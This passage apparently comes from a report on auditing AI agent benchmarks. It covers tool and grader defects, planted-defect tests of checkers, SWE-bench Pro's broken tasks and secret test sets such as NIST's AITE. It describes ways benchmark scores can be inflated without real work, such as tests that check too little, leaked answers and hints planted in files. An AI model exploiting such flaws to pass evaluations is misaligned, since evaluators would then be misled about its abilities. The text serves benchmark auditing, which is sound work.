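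Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed seven tool defects and one grader problem across 34 tools in four benchmarks. The grader is from MedAgentBench, which tests agents on medical records. When an agent tries to change a record, the tool reports success but changes nothing. The benchmark's developers chose this simplification and explained it in their paper, but the agent never sees the explanation. The grader accepts the tool's message as evidence that the change took place. The score therefore shows whether the agent sent a correct request, but a reader could easily think it means the record was updated.

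To trace the phone defect to scores, the researchers had to make the same distinctions between presence, use and effect. In 1,135 of the 2,285 phone tasks, the grader reads data that the defect can alter, but none of the reference solutions triggers the defect. The researchers then constructed 1,120 runs that did trigger it, and the grader gave all of them full marks. After they repaired the tool, the grader failed all of them. The defect can therefore change a score, but nobody knows how often it has done so.

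Seven of these eight findings came from people reading the code, so the automatic checker contributed less than the findings suggest. The researchers also tested 12 tools, chosen in advance, from the security benchmark AgentDojo, and the checker found one defect that nobody had suspected. Together with earlier checks, these tests covered all 25 AgentDojo tools that change data. At least 5 of the 25 don't behave as described. Seventeen got the verdict "conforms", but the researchers warn that this doesn't prove those tools are sound.

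### Testing the audit with planted defects

The warning rests on a test of the checker in which the researchers planted 51 defects in the real tools. The checker caught 11, missed 33 and could not score the other 7. In 29 of the 33 misses, a condition covered the defect but no test call exposed it. Some of those 29 defects may not have affected the tool's behaviour. All 25 of the checker's alarms in the planted-defect tests, some of them on a small practice system, were correct. But it flagged 2 of 5 harmless cases that the researchers had designed to look like defects. An alarm from this checker is therefore fairly good evidence of a defect, but a pass is weak evidence that there is none.

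Auditors can use the same technique for leaks. Suppose an auditor plants 20 answers in a benchmark's files, and a search finds 15 of them as well as 6 real leaks. The search found 75% of the planted answers, so the estimated number of real leaks is 6/0.75 = 8, and about two remain. This works only if the planted answers are as hard to find as the real leaks, and the auditor has to remove all the planted answers before anyone uses the benchmark.

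Ahmadi Achachlouei's November 2026 study shows how badly a set of checks can do on defects that its author did not foresee. The study built a synthetic test for AI agents that help banks validate their credit models. Each version came with automatic checks of the test itself:

| Version | Checks passed | Defects present |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 of 15 | Three, including wording that hinted at the answer |
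| 0.4 | 41 of 41 | Five, including a comparison that never ran the program it was meant to check |
| 0.6 | 62 of 62 | One: missing answers dropped out of the error rate |
| 0.7, altered copies | 64 of 64 | A reworded hint at the answer, planted on purpose |

The author found the nine defects in the first three rows through AI-assisted reviews, then recreated them as 16 planted defects. The current checks reject all 16, but three had passed until the author wrote checks aimed at them. The result shows that these old defects can't return unnoticed. To estimate how many new ones the checks would catch, someone else would have to plant defects that the author has never seen.

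The last row comes closer to such a test. The check for hints relied on exact wording, so it missed a change log that mentioned a "superseded parameter table", which would point an agent towards the fault. Each of three such hints passed all 64 checks. Ahmadi Achachlouei concludes that a list of forbidden words can't certify that a test contains no hints, and that independent reviewers have to look for them. The study is small and no AI agent has taken the test yet, but any benchmark that searches its files for fixed phrases has the same weakness.

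### Recording an unknown dependency as unknown

The example manifest had a line for inputs that nobody can observe, such as text that a model's provider adds to the prompt. Leaving that line out would treat those inputs as absent. In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated the consequences of doing this in an industrial setting. An agent might change the design of a battery's cooling plate, for instance, and the software must then follow links from one item to the next to work out which simulations and reports are out of date.

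The researchers hid some of the links and compared three policies, with 200 runs at each level:

| Links hidden | Hidden links treated as absent: affected items missed | Treated as present: items wrongly included per run | Recorded as unknown: items left unresolved per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.08% | 0.015 | 0.230 |
| 10% | 13.23% | 0.025 | 0.570 |
| 20% | 38.44% | 0.065 | 1.770 |
| 40% | 61.73% | 0.085 | 3.045 |

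Under the third policy, the software first follows the known links to find the items that are certainly affected. It then follows the known and unknown links together to find everything that might be affected, and marks the items found only in this second step as unresolved. This policy produced no confirmed errors of either kind, partly because an unresolved item can't count as an error.

By these figures, the best policy here would have been to treat hidden links as present. At the highest level, about 2.96 of the 3.045 unresolved items per run really were affected. An evaluation may be different, because many inputs that could leak an answer probably don't. An auditor who assumed that they all did might throw out many sound results.

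Keeping unknowns also delays acceptable changes. In another of the paper's simulations, four required observations each went missing 20% of the time. Software that treated a missing observation as a pass let a hazardous change through in 48 of 200 runs. Recording it as unknown let none through but held up 55.5% of the acceptable changes until the observations came back.

The simulation makes all three policies look better than they should, because the software knew which links were in doubt. The most troublesome dependency in an evaluation is one that nobody has thought of, and it won't appear on any list, even as "unknown". Wang, Liu and colleagues accept a similar limit for their inventory of checks, which can be complete only relative to the requirements someone wrote down.

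Auditors can record one of three results for each input on their list: a leak found, no leak found by a named check, or not checked. Similarly, when Bellibatlu and colleagues couldn't obtain the grading code for one benchmark, they recorded the number of tasks exposed to a defect as "not computable" rather than zero.

### SWE-bench Pro: a replacement that needed its own audit

Readers can easily mistake a clean audit for one kind of problem for evidence that a benchmark has no others. When OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, its evidence was that no model had reproduced a complete gold patch when questioned about the tasks. That check could not show whether the tests were fair or whether the containers held the fixes.

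Less than five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the announcement to 8 July. OpenAI had first run an automatic filter over the 731 public tasks, their tests and models' attempts at them, and the filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which confirmed 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

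The faults fell into four groups:

- tests that demand details the instructions don't mention;
- instructions that omit something the hidden tests require;
- instructions that contradict the tests;
- tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix passes.

In one task, the instructions required a line of text to start with one space, but the hidden tests required two. A model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

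None of the four is a leak. The first three mostly lower scores, and the fourth raises them without any answer reaching the model. The readable fixes in SWE-bench Pro's version history are a separate problem, which has to be corrected independently of the tests. Both problems can affect the same score, and their errors may partly cancel out, so a plausible score is not evidence that either problem is absent.

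The two reviews also disagreed about how often tests check too little. The engineers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Such faults are probably harder to notice because nothing fails. Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, and the other 445 had passed only the automatic filter. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% could therefore be too low.

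### Secret test sets

After both audits, OpenAI called for new tests written by experts instead of tasks taken from public code. In February it had specifically recommended writing them in private. A secret test can't end up in a web crawl, and an agent can't find its answers on a public website.

The US government is trying this on a larger scale. In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on unseen data. According to NIST (2026), data providers contribute a task and an original dataset that others can't access, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. It began with three tests and results from one model, and intends to expand to hundreds. NIST's *FAQs* list the first subjects as quantum dots, genomics and events in videos.

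The closed environment matters as much as the secret data. If evaluators send secret questions to a commercial model over the internet, its developer receives them, so a single run can end the secrecy. A neutral operator also removes the conflict of interest that arises when a company scores its own models on private tests it wrote.

Secrecy doesn't prevent every leak. Whoever supplied the data still has a copy, and similar material may already be public. The harness can expose an answer during the run. Secrecy also doesn't fix faulty tests, and it makes them harder for others to find. NIST protects the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive government material. It publishes each model's scores along with the dataset, task, metric and uncertainty. Outsiders can compare the scores but can't read the questions or the grader.

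Most of the audits in this section would be impossible under those conditions. OpenAI's reviewers needed the hidden tests and gold patches, BenchGuard and BenchJack need the benchmark's files, and the MedAgentBench problem was found because the code was public. An outsider also can't run a null agent on a secret test or search a web crawl for its questions. Attestation could prove that every model was tested on the same files, but not that the files were sound.

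The operator of a secret test can still let outsiders check some of it. It can admit independent auditors under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the scores of null agents and of models that see only part of each question. It can also retire a random sample of questions after each round and release them with their answers and grading code. By the bound given earlier, if outsiders examined 60 such questions and found no faults, at most about 5% of the full set would be faulty, assuming they missed nothing. But released questions can't be used in later rounds, so a small test could release only a few, which would give a much looser bound.
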